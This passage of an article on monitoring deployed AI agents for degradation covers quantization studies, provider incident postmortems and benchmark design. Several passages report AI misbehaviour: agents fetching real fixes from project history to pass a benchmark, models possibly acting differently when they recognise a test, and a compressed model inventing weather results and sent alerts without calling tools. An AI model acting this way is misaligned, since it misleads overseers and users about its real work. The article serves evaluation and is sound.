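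The harness can also hide the problem. Jang and colleagues added a step that intercepted each invalid call, gave the agent the error message and let it retry up to three times. Calls to unavailable tools fell to 2.9% in the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B, and its success rate rose by 5.9 points to 71.3%, above the 66.7% the 16-bit version scored without this step. If a provider added such a step when it compressed the model, the outcome score could go up.

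### Which models are at risk

Neither size nor architecture predicted which models degraded. Jang and colleagues argue that the best warning sign is a mistake that the model already makes at full precision. Of the 1,646 unavailable tools that the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B tried to call, only three had names that the 16-bit version had never tried. Almost all of the 1,646 were real tools on the customer's side. Compression mainly made an existing confusion about who may use which tool much more frequent.

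In their explanation, a model gives every candidate token a numerical score and, in this experiment, picks the highest. The correct token leads its closest rival by a margin m. Quantization adds a random error η to that margin, and the model makes a new mistake if m + η falls below zero. If η is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the rival overtakes a lead of 0.3 about 27% of the time and a lead of 3 almost never. Compression therefore changes close decisions, and a model that already makes a certain mistake occasionally probably faces many close decisions of that kind.

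The explanation also requires the model to have more narrow successes than narrow failures, because random error that averages zero corrects some narrowly wrong choices as well as spoiling some narrowly right ones. Jang and colleagues did not record token probabilities, so they could not check how close the decisions were. They did test one alternative explanation, that compression makes an agent lose track of its instructions as the conversation gets longer. If so, the damage should have grown towards the end of an episode, but the 4-bit version made 1.3 to 2 times as many such errors at every stage.

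A low error rate at full precision tells us more about the effect of compression than a high one does. The Qwen-3.6 models almost never called unavailable tools, and compression barely changed that. But at 16 bits, Gemma-4-26B-A4B called unavailable tools as often as its larger relative, and compression raised its rate by less than four points. The 4-bit recipes also differed between the two families, which may explain part of the contrast.

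This suggests that a baseline for a deployed model should record which tool errors the model already makes and how often, because those errors are the most likely to become more frequent if the model later loses precision. Jang and colleagues expect other small changes to the weights to have the same effect, though they tested only quantization.

### Different attempts, similar totals

A model's overall score can stay flat while its results on many individual tasks change, because the gains and losses cancel out. On the telecom tasks, the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B did worse than the original on 33, better on 26 and equally well on 55.

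Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, investigated such reversals with small Qwen3 agents on τ²-bench. They found the first point in an episode where the 4-bit agent and its 16-bit original chose different actions, inserted the original's action, and let the 4-bit agent continue. Across four setups, this changed the outcome of 16% to 21% of episodes. About as many changed from failure to success as from success to failure, so the overall success rate hardly changed. On 34 telecom tasks held out for a final check, inserting the 16-bit model's action caused slightly more failures than it prevented.

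The researchers then repeated the experiment with a second 4-bit copy of the same model, which they had made with a different sample of calibration data. Its actions changed about as many outcomes as the 16-bit original's did. Some outcomes changed even when the researchers only reversed the order of the arguments in a tool call, which does not affect what the call does.

A tester should judge degradation by the difference between the number of tasks the model newly fails and the number it newly passes, not by how many results change. If 20 results out of 100 change after an update, the model may have started failing 20 tasks it used to pass, or it may have lost 10 and gained 10, which leaves its score the same.

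Harsher compression did produce a net loss in some cases. Lyu and colleagues tested five harsher settings and had the 16-bit model finish each episode from the point where the compressed and 16-bit versions diverged. This clearly raised success in two settings, by 12 points for a model with a 4-bit cache of its earlier computations and by 18 points for a model with weights crudely rounded to 3 bits.

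Compression can also change how a coding agent solves problems without much changing how many it solves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four models 115 competition programming problems, three times each, and let them run their code up to five times per problem. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits. At 16 bits, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after at least one run. With 4-bit AWQ weights, it solved none without running code and 25 after at least one run.

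This shows that two versions of a model with nearly the same score can use their tools very differently. It does not show that the model's first drafts got worse, because a model that always runs its code may still have written it correctly the first time. The test was also too hard to reveal small losses. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved fewer than 8% of the problems at either precision, and the largest model's drop from 13.9% to 10.7% narrowly missed statistical significance in Mehboob and colleagues' problem-by-problem analysis.

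Even the direction of an effect may differ between setups. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, found that an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered from temporary tool failures 35 points more often than the 4-bit version under one prompt and 50 points less often under another. Changing the scoring rules could also reverse such comparisons.

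### Where performance collapses

At low enough precision, the damage becomes obvious. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three Polish-focused models with 7 to 11 billion parameters at six precision levels, from 8 bits down to 2. The agents received requests in Polish and used five tools, defined in English, from a simulated weather service. Some of the 67 tasks needed a single tool call, while others needed up to six, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones.

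| Tasks passed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 81% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 45% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

All three models' scores collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, although they ranged from 19% to 81% at 8 bits. The three cases are not fully independent, because Bielik-Minitron-7B is a cut-down version of the 11-billion-parameter model. In an earlier run, the drop seemed to fall between 4 and 3 bits, but this was due to a scoring error, which Prejzner corrected.

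At bit widths above the point where scores collapsed, using fewer bits did not reliably lower the score. Bielik-11B did worse at 4 bits than at 3, and Prejzner has no explanation for this. The dip may be noise, since it is no longer significant once duplicate tasks are removed and the number of comparisons is taken into account. Someone monitoring a model cannot tell from a small drop how far the provider has compressed it, or rule out compression because the score is steady.

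Prejzner originally wanted to know whether compression harms agentic work before it harms general quality, but the study could not answer this because it did not measure general quality.

The models failed in different ways at 2 bits. Of Bielik-11B's 64 failures, 37 ended at the first step, when the model gave a final answer without calling any tool. In nearly all of these it reported a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that it had made up. Bielik-Minitron-7B typically failed later, after four steps and about six times as many tokens. Llama-PLLuM-8B mostly chose wrong values or wrong calls, as it had at every other precision. An alarm for unusually long episodes would have missed most of Bielik-11B's 2-bit failures, which were shorter than its successes.

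## What the tests caught and missed in real incidents

Unlike researchers who compress a model, a provider whose customers complain that a product has got worse does not know what changed or when, and may not be sure that anything changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published three detailed accounts of investigating such complaints, and in all three, user reports alerted the company to the problem.

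Both companies describe the faults in detail but say little about the tests. Neither names its benchmarks or gives the number of tasks, and it is often unclear whether a test required tool use.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A fault in one part of this system can therefore affect only some customers. In August 2025, three faults in the serving stack overlapped.

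The earliest problem began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Ordinary short requests got worse answers there. The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

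This fault was rare on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below one in 250,000 on Google's Vertex AI. A tester monitoring Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed it.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the Google chips that serve its own API. The affected models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a status notice that puts the duration for Opus 4.1 at 56.5 hours and mentions problems with tool calls in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

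The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates the code that runs Claude into instructions for Google's chips. Anthropic had known since December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes went missing, and had added a workaround. In late August it rewrote the code that picks tokens and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behaviour also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

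Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on its small model Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. A second notice, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *Anthropic status*, says the bug lasted from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 3 a week later, after noticing user complaints consistent with the same bug.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Some of the early complaints may have been unrelated to the faults, since only the routing error existed then and it affected less than 1% of requests. Privacy rules also slowed the engineers down by limiting their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

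Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers make spot checks, and tries the change on a small group of users. Its evaluations missed the decline users described. Anthropic says this was because it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Scores on agentic tests could have stayed flat because agents recovered from errors. An agent that reruns a command broken by a stray Thai character, for example, can still finish the task. Static benchmarks allow no second attempt, so if their scores also stayed flat, the more likely reason is that so few requests were affected.

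A calculation shows how much rarity matters. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of a set of tasks, and only 60% when it runs on the wrong servers. (Anthropic has published no such figures.) By the same standards as in the earlier calculations, a tester would need these numbers of episodes:

| Episodes on the wrong servers | Success rate | Episodes needed before and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.8% | 980,000 |
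| 16% | 76.8% | 2,600 |
| All | 60% | 82 |

No one runs a million episodes to check a server, and even 2,600 would have been impractical here because the share stood at 16% for only an hour. A tester who could send every episode to the suspect servers would need only 82. For a fault like this, testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer episodes than enlarging a test of average traffic.

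Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later requests tended to go there too. If each request had been routed independently, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have sent about a third of 50-step episodes to a wrong server at least once. With sticky routing, most episodes avoided the fault entirely and a few hit it repeatedly, which helps explain why users gave conflicting reports.

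About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, far more than the share of requests misrouted in even the worst hour. This is because someone who starts many sessions over several weeks has many chances to land on a wrong server. Users' combined sessions made up a much larger sample than Anthropic's tests, but nobody was scoring the results.

### Codex, October 2025

OpenAI began its investigation with no known fault, after users increasingly reported that Codex was performing worse since around 15 September 2025, when the company launched the GPT-5-Codex model. The team saw no immediate sign of this in its own use of the product or in its main business metrics. A group of engineers still spent a week solely on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. Tibo reports that they found several smaller problems.

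One problem was in the serving stack. The engineers ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware and found that some older machines gave slightly worse results. A statistical model relating users' return rates to the details of their requests gave some support to this finding. OpenAI removed the machines but has not said how much traffic they handled or for how long, so the loss to users could have been negligible. Separate tests made the difference visible, whereas an average over all the hardware would have diluted it.

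Another problem was in the harness. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the rest and continues from the summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. OpenAI changed the feature so that the model would no longer summarise its own summaries.

The share of sessions that used compaction had been growing, which could make Codex seem worse from month to month even if compaction itself had not changed. In that case, Codex would have scored the same on a fixed set of tasks every time. A test of short tasks would not have triggered compaction at all, since none of them would fill the context window.

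The engineers also found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose so that its output fits a required structure. The bug could make Codex change languages mid-sentence. In OpenAI's example, an explanation of some English-language code switches to Korean. OpenAI believes the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if all those sessions had failed, the outcome score would have fallen by at most a quarter of a percentage point, but a reader could tell from a single such reply that something was wrong.

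Better feedback tools helped with problems of this kind. OpenAI let users attach a complaint to a particular conversation, which engineers could trace to the exact hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Some showed Codex deleting and recreating a file after failing to edit it. This is harmless if the agent finishes, but the user can lose the file if the agent is interrupted between the two steps. A benchmark that lets every episode run to its end would count this risky method as a success.

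OpenAI found no measurable harm from several suspected causes. Its evaluations found no regression from turning on web search or from two months of prompt changes. They also covered every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards, and showed that an improved editing tool in version 0.45 performed equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. Engineers also compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months. They found two extra newline characters around the description of its tools, and concluded after further analysis that these made no difference.

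Results like these narrow the search for a cause, which is an underrated use of a benchmark. How strongly they rule out a suspected cause depends on the smallest drop the test could have detected, which OpenAI has not published.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code got worse while the model it used stayed the same. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected its toolkit for building agents and its Cowork product, but not the API, so a benchmark that called the model through the API with its own harness would have shown no decline.

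On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model occasionally thought so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own evaluations, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent work with much less delay on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

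Anthropic's tests detected the loss in this case, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that the internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three issues. Anthropic judged the loss acceptable in exchange for speed and later decided that this was the wrong trade-off. It had also announced the change inside the product, so this was a disclosed trade-off and not, strictly, capability degradation. Users who missed the notice had the same experience as if the change had not been disclosed. Most of them stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

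The next change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to make it cheaper for users to resume old sessions by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but the harness kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model went on editing files and running commands with less and less memory of why it was doing so. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

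MiniMax's M2 model lost many points on some agentic benchmarks when its harness dropped earlier reasoning. But an ordinary run of those benchmarks, with any number of episodes, would have missed the bug in Claude Code, because the bug appeared only after the agent had been idle for an hour and benchmarks do not normally include such a long pause.

Real users do return to stale sessions. Willison, who had 11 sessions open when the postmortem appeared, estimated spending more time prompting in stale sessions than in recent ones. Anthropic calls stale sessions a corner case and has not published how common they are.

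The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code along with the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

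In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no regression in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, its engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

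The first tests may have been too small. If Claude completes 80% of the tasks and the instruction lowers that rate by three percentage points, a tester needs about 2,900 episodes with the instruction and 2,900 without it to detect the drop reliably. With 500 of each, the chance of detecting it is about one in five. OpenAI had approved its prompt changes six months earlier on the same kind of evidence, so it could also have missed a drop of this size.

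The first tests may also have contained the wrong tasks, which is InfoQ's reading. Anthropic mentions a drop on only one evaluation in the broader set. If brevity harms a particular kind of task, such as one where the model needs to write out a plan between tool calls, a larger sample of other tasks would not have revealed the harm. A drop on one evaluation among many can arise by chance, though this is less likely when two models drop on the same evaluation.

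Some users had enough records to check for degradation themselves. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from studying the code before changing it to editing straight away. This is consistent with the faults Anthropic found. It shows that the agent's behaviour changed, but not that its capability degraded, because the users' work may also have changed.

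### Incidents since May 2026

OpenAI has disclosed several problems since then, in much less detail. On 15 May, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, wrote that the team was looking into reports about GPT-5.5, had found nothing conclusive and that "systems are healthy". Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when users turn out to have only got used to the model and want more. According to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Sottiaux announced the next day that the team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of degraded performance, but OpenAI did not say what they were. Users were probably experiencing a real fault while whatever the team was monitoring looked normal.

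In August, some ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-5.6 got answers from the smaller GPT-5.5-mini. They proved this without a benchmark. *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes one user's data from a request on 23 August, which lists GPT-5.6 as the model requested and GPT-5.5-mini as the model that replied. The same user saw normal routing again on 26 August. *August 26 Update*, a post by another customer, reports that OpenAI acknowledged the fault and said it affected about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes.

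If the smaller model completed 60% of a set of tasks and the larger one 80%, misrouting 3% of episodes would lower the score by 0.6 points, which few benchmarks could detect. The label in the request data clearly showed the switch from a single reply, but not why it had happened. In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, an apparent staff member says that OpenAI also deliberately limits some accounts' access to models, depending on their activity. A user in the same thread complains that the chat window kept showing the larger model's name.

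Infrequent tests can also easily miss short faults. Starting on 14 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra returned some incomplete or malformed responses for about 10.5 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). A brief weekly test has about a 6% chance of falling within a window of that length.

Other faults appear only when servers are busy. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that handles hundreds of millions of calls from coding agents a day, reported that its GLM-5 models produced garbled and repeated text during complex coding tasks. openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes these faults as anomalies under high load. A benchmark run at a quiet hour, or on a test server with no other customers, may never reproduce them.

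A provider's status page offers little help in deciding which of these to count. OpenAI opened an incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, and its first update gave no cause and did not make clear whether the model's answers had got worse or requests were failing.

### Rare, untested or too small

The faults differ in how a better test could have found them.

| Fault | Layer | Share affected | Duration | What the company's evaluations showed |
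|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Serving stack | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days | Missed |
| Claude: corrupted output | Serving stack | Unpublished | 3 to 8 days | Missed |
| Claude: compiler bug | Serving stack | Unpublished | About 9 days on Haiku 3.5 | Missed |
| Codex: older hardware | Serving stack | Unpublished | Unpublished | Slight loss |
| Codex: repeated compaction | Harness | A growing share of sessions | Unpublished | Loss that grew with each compaction |
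| Codex: language switching | Serving stack | Under 0.25% of sessions | Unpublished | No result published |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Harness | Users on the default setting | 34 days | Slight loss, known before release |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Harness | Sessions resumed after an hour | 15 days | Missed |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | Harness | Unpublished | 4 days | Missed at first, then a 3% drop |

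Running more episodes would have helped most in detecting the effect of the brevity instruction, provided that they included the kind of work it harmed. More episodes could also have revealed the misrouting, but only in numbers that no tester would run. Testing each group of servers separately, as OpenAI did with its hardware, would have been far more practical. No number of ordinary episodes would have revealed the deleted reasoning; the tester would have had to add an hour's pause to the episode. Anthropic has not published enough to show whether tests missed the corrupted output and the compiler bug because the errors were rare or because the model recovered from them.

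These incidents give agentic benchmarks only partial support. Deleted reasoning and repeated compaction can be detected only in long episodes, and both were serious enough for users to notice. But the misrouting, the stray characters and the compiler bug could each spoil a single reply, and a question test samples single replies with less computation. A multi-step test also finds only the faults that can occur in its episodes, so short tasks in a fresh session would have missed both harness faults.

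No company's benchmark was the first to detect the problem in any of these cases, but published incidents leave out many of the faults that benchmarks may catch. When an evaluation catches a fault before release, customers never encounter it and the company has no reason to publish a postmortem. Anthropic and OpenAI may have stopped many faults this way, but their accounts don't include enough information to estimate how many.

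## Choosing the tasks and the setup

Most published agentic benchmarks are designed to rank models against each other. A tester tracking one model over time needs tasks that stay the same for months, initial scores high enough for a decline to show, and a test cheap enough to run every week.

Changing a benchmark's tasks can make scores from different dates incomparable, even if it barely affects how models rank. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks, from software repair to scientific computing, that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and compared 19 agents before and after repairing the tasks. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the agents stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Someone choosing a model could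 have used either version, but a tester who switched versions between two weekly runs could have recorded a 12-point improvement in a model that had not changed, or missed a real decline of that size.

Public leaderboards also change often to keep up with new models. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions between May and November 2026. In that time, the company replaced one of the index's three components twice, used four versions of Terminal-Bench for another, and changed how it scores the third. An agent's May and November scores are therefore not comparable.

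Cost matters less for ranking models than for monitoring them, because a ranking needs only one full run per model. Snorkel AI, a data company that publishes a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, lists one run at $1,300 and another at $9,600. Repeating the $9,600 run every week would cost about $500,000 a year.

### How hard the tasks should be

A fault is unlikely to take the same number of points off every task, since a task that the model passes 2% of the time cannot lose five points. A more plausible assumption is that it lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same small amount δ on every task, where p is the pass rate. The pass rate then falls by about δ × p(1 − p). The result of a single run has a variance of p(1 − p), and the number of runs needed to detect a drop is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the drop:

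runs needed ∝ p(1 − p) ÷ [δ × p(1 − p)]² = 1 ÷ [δ² × p(1 − p)]

Tasks with a 50% pass rate need the fewest runs to detect a given shift in the log-odds of passing, because p(1 − p) is largest there, at 0.25. At a 90% pass rate it is only 0.09, so a tester needs 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or about 2.8 times as many runs, to detect the same shift.

| Pass rate before the fault | Drop when the log-odds fall by 0.1 | Runs needed, compared with a 50% task |
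|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 1 |
| 30% or 70% | 2.1 points | 1.2 times |
| 20% or 80% | 1.6 points | 1.6 times |
| 10% or 90% | 0.9 points | 2.8 times |
| 5% or 95% | 0.5 points | 5.3 times |
| 1% or 99% | 0.1 points | 25 times |

The best task difficulty depends on how the fault acts. If one mistake ruins an episode and the fault raises the chance of a mistake by the same proportion at every step, the most informative tasks are those the model passes about 20% of the time. Under the same assumption, a task with a 90% pass rate needs 4.8 times as many runs as one with a 50% pass rate. A tester can't know in advance which assumption will fit, but tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% work reasonably well under both.

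Tasks should be selected by their individual pass rates, not the suite's average. A suite can average 50% because the model always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others, and its score would barely change after a small fault. So the tester has to run each candidate task several times, perhaps ten, and keep those that the model passes three to seven times. Some easy tasks will get in by luck, since a model with a true pass rate of 90% on a task has about a 7% chance of passing it seven times or fewer in ten runs. Scores on these tasks will tend to rise on the next run, which could hide a real decline, so the baseline should come from fresh runs made after the selection.

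A few very easy tasks are still worth keeping. Their pass rates barely change when the model's capability shifts slightly, but if the model fails a task it has passed 200 times in a row, something has probably broken outright.

### Benchmarks with little room left

Several familiar agentic benchmarks are now too easy for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.1% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Detecting a small shift at that level would take at least 25 times as many runs as on tasks the model passes half the time. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports a score of 87.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench.

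SWE-Bench Pro tests how well an agent can make changes to real software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that top scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By September 2026, Morph, a vendor of coding tools, listed a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, taken from a collection of developers' own results. But the highest score in the standard setup run by Scale AI, which released the benchmark, was 61.5%. Morph found no score for several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, in either the developers' results or Scale AI's.

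OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. In one, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. If that is right, a model that has never seen the answers should score at most about 85%. The highest scores are above that, so either the audit was too strict or the models that earned them had memorized some answers.

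The replacements currently have plenty of room in both directions:

| Older benchmark | A recent high score | Newer benchmark | A recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 99.1% | τ³-bench banking | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 89.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

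The banking score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, and the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score comes from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Vellum. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the FrontierCode score and leaves out all three older benchmarks. It also reports scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Scores on these benchmarks may not stay mid-range for long, since the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored only 32.4% on FrontierCode and 31.4% on AutomationBench.

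A benchmark can also be too hard. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes ProgramBench, in which an agent has to recreate 200 existing programs. The best model at the time reproduced 3% of them to a reasonable standard, so its score had almost no room to fall.

The newest benchmark may be too hard for an older or smaller model. In the Terminal-Bench team's results, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 74.6% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 14.6% on version 3.0. A tester monitoring Sonnet 5 alone could combine tasks from both versions, and would need harder tasks only when a better model replaces Sonnet 5.

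### When passing the tests is not enough

FrontierCode also differs from SWE-Bench Pro in what it counts as success. Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide which changes go into the code. A solution that passes the software tests still gets no credit if it has a flaw that would make a maintainer reject it.

In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that passed a benchmark's tests. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They did not know which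 patches came from AI. The main analysis covered only the AI patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, and METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness. The maintainers objected to the style of some AI patches, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. For monitoring, the risk is that a model could write worse code after an update while its test score stays the same.

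Human review would be too expensive and inconsistent to repeat every week. FrontierCode uses a language model to judge part of code quality, but the judge can change too, as when Artificial Analysis switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Luna for grading one part of its index. A practical compromise is to use software tests for the weekly score and save every patch. If users complain about quality, a single judge can then compare old and new patches.

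### Keeping the tasks the same

Benchmarks usually run each task in a container, a packaged copy of the operating system, programs and files that the task needs. Pinning the container to an exact version stops software updates from changing the task. Terminal-Bench 2.0 did this, yet the Terminal-Bench team reported in May 2026 that nine tasks had changed because they depended on something on the internet. Terminal-Bench (2025) explains that a solution to an earlier task, downloading a YouTube video, could work one day and fail the next because YouTube changed its defences against bots so often.

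The tester can prevent this by cutting the agent off from the live internet and giving it saved copies of web pages, software packages and tool results. Recorded replies work well when a search has few sensible queries, but an agent may make a request that nobody recorded. A small simulated service, such as the shop database in *τ-bench*, can answer any valid request and still start every episode in the same state.

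Each task also needs a reference solution, a set of actions known to pass. Terminal-Bench includes a human-written one for every task. The tester can replay all the reference solutions just before each weekly run, which costs almost nothing because it uses no model. If a solution fails, the task or its check has broken, and the tester should leave that task out of both the new score and the baseline.

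Replaying a reference solution can't reveal every fault in a task. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark's SQL dialect. A reference solution written to satisfy those tests would have passed every time. Someone still has to read a sample of failed episodes and check that the failures were fair.

When tasks have time limits, a slow server can make a model seem less capable. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task eight hours in version 4.0, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time. A monitoring suite should have similarly generous limits and record speed separately. Processor and memory allowances should also stay fixed, since eight of the tasks repaired in version 2.1 had too few resources for some valid solutions to finish reliably.

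Testers sometimes have to correct a task midway through a series. Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish three kinds of change. A change to what the agent sees, such as its instructions or time limit, requires new runs. A change to the check requires only regrading, and a change to the documentation requires neither. Since version 3.0, the benchmark has saved the files an agent produces and checked them in a separate container, so testers can regrade old attempts with a corrected check. A tester who does the same in another benchmark can correct a check and keep the baseline.

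### Private tasks and recognizable tests

Models may have seen public tasks in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave growing contamination as a reason to abandon that benchmark. Memorization may hide degradation even when a tester compares a model only with itself, because the model may still recall answers after a fault has damaged its ability to solve new problems. An unannounced update trained on the tasks could also raise the score while the model gets worse at other tasks.

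Agents can look up public answers as well. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up the benchmark for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it found agents retrieving the real fix from the project's saved history or from the internet. It hid the history and blocked GitHub, which hosts the projects. If a network setting changed between two runs, a score that partly depended on such searches could drop sharply with no change in the model.

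Private tasks avoid most of these problems, but they don't stay entirely private because every run sends them to the provider. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A few spare tasks written at the start can replace any that leak.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. If the effect is the same before and after an update, it largely cancels out when the scores are compared. But an update could also make the model better at recognizing tests, which could change its score even if its performance for customers stayed the same. Tasks are harder to recognize as tests when they are adapted from the tester's real work and sent from an ordinary account at ordinary hours.

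### The real product or a fixed harness

The tester also has to choose a harness. Running the real product, such as Codex or Claude Code with its normal updates, tests all three layers that a user depends on. Calling the model through a small, fixed harness leaves out the product's prompts, tools and memory management, so a drop in the score points to the weights or the serving stack.

CAIS ran three OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro both in Codex and in Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. The two smaller models scored much lower in the simple harness:

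| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

In Terminus-2, the smallest model scored 13 points below the largest, but in Codex the gap was less than three points. In a newer and more extreme example, MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in a harness that kept the model's reasoning between actions, and 62.7% in the standard one. A minimal harness can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is for users. This does not harm monitoring if the harness stays fixed and the scores remain near the middle of the scale, but the tester should select tasks separately for each setup.

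Running both setups on the same tasks gives a first indication of where a fault lies:

| Score in the product | Score in the fixed harness | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
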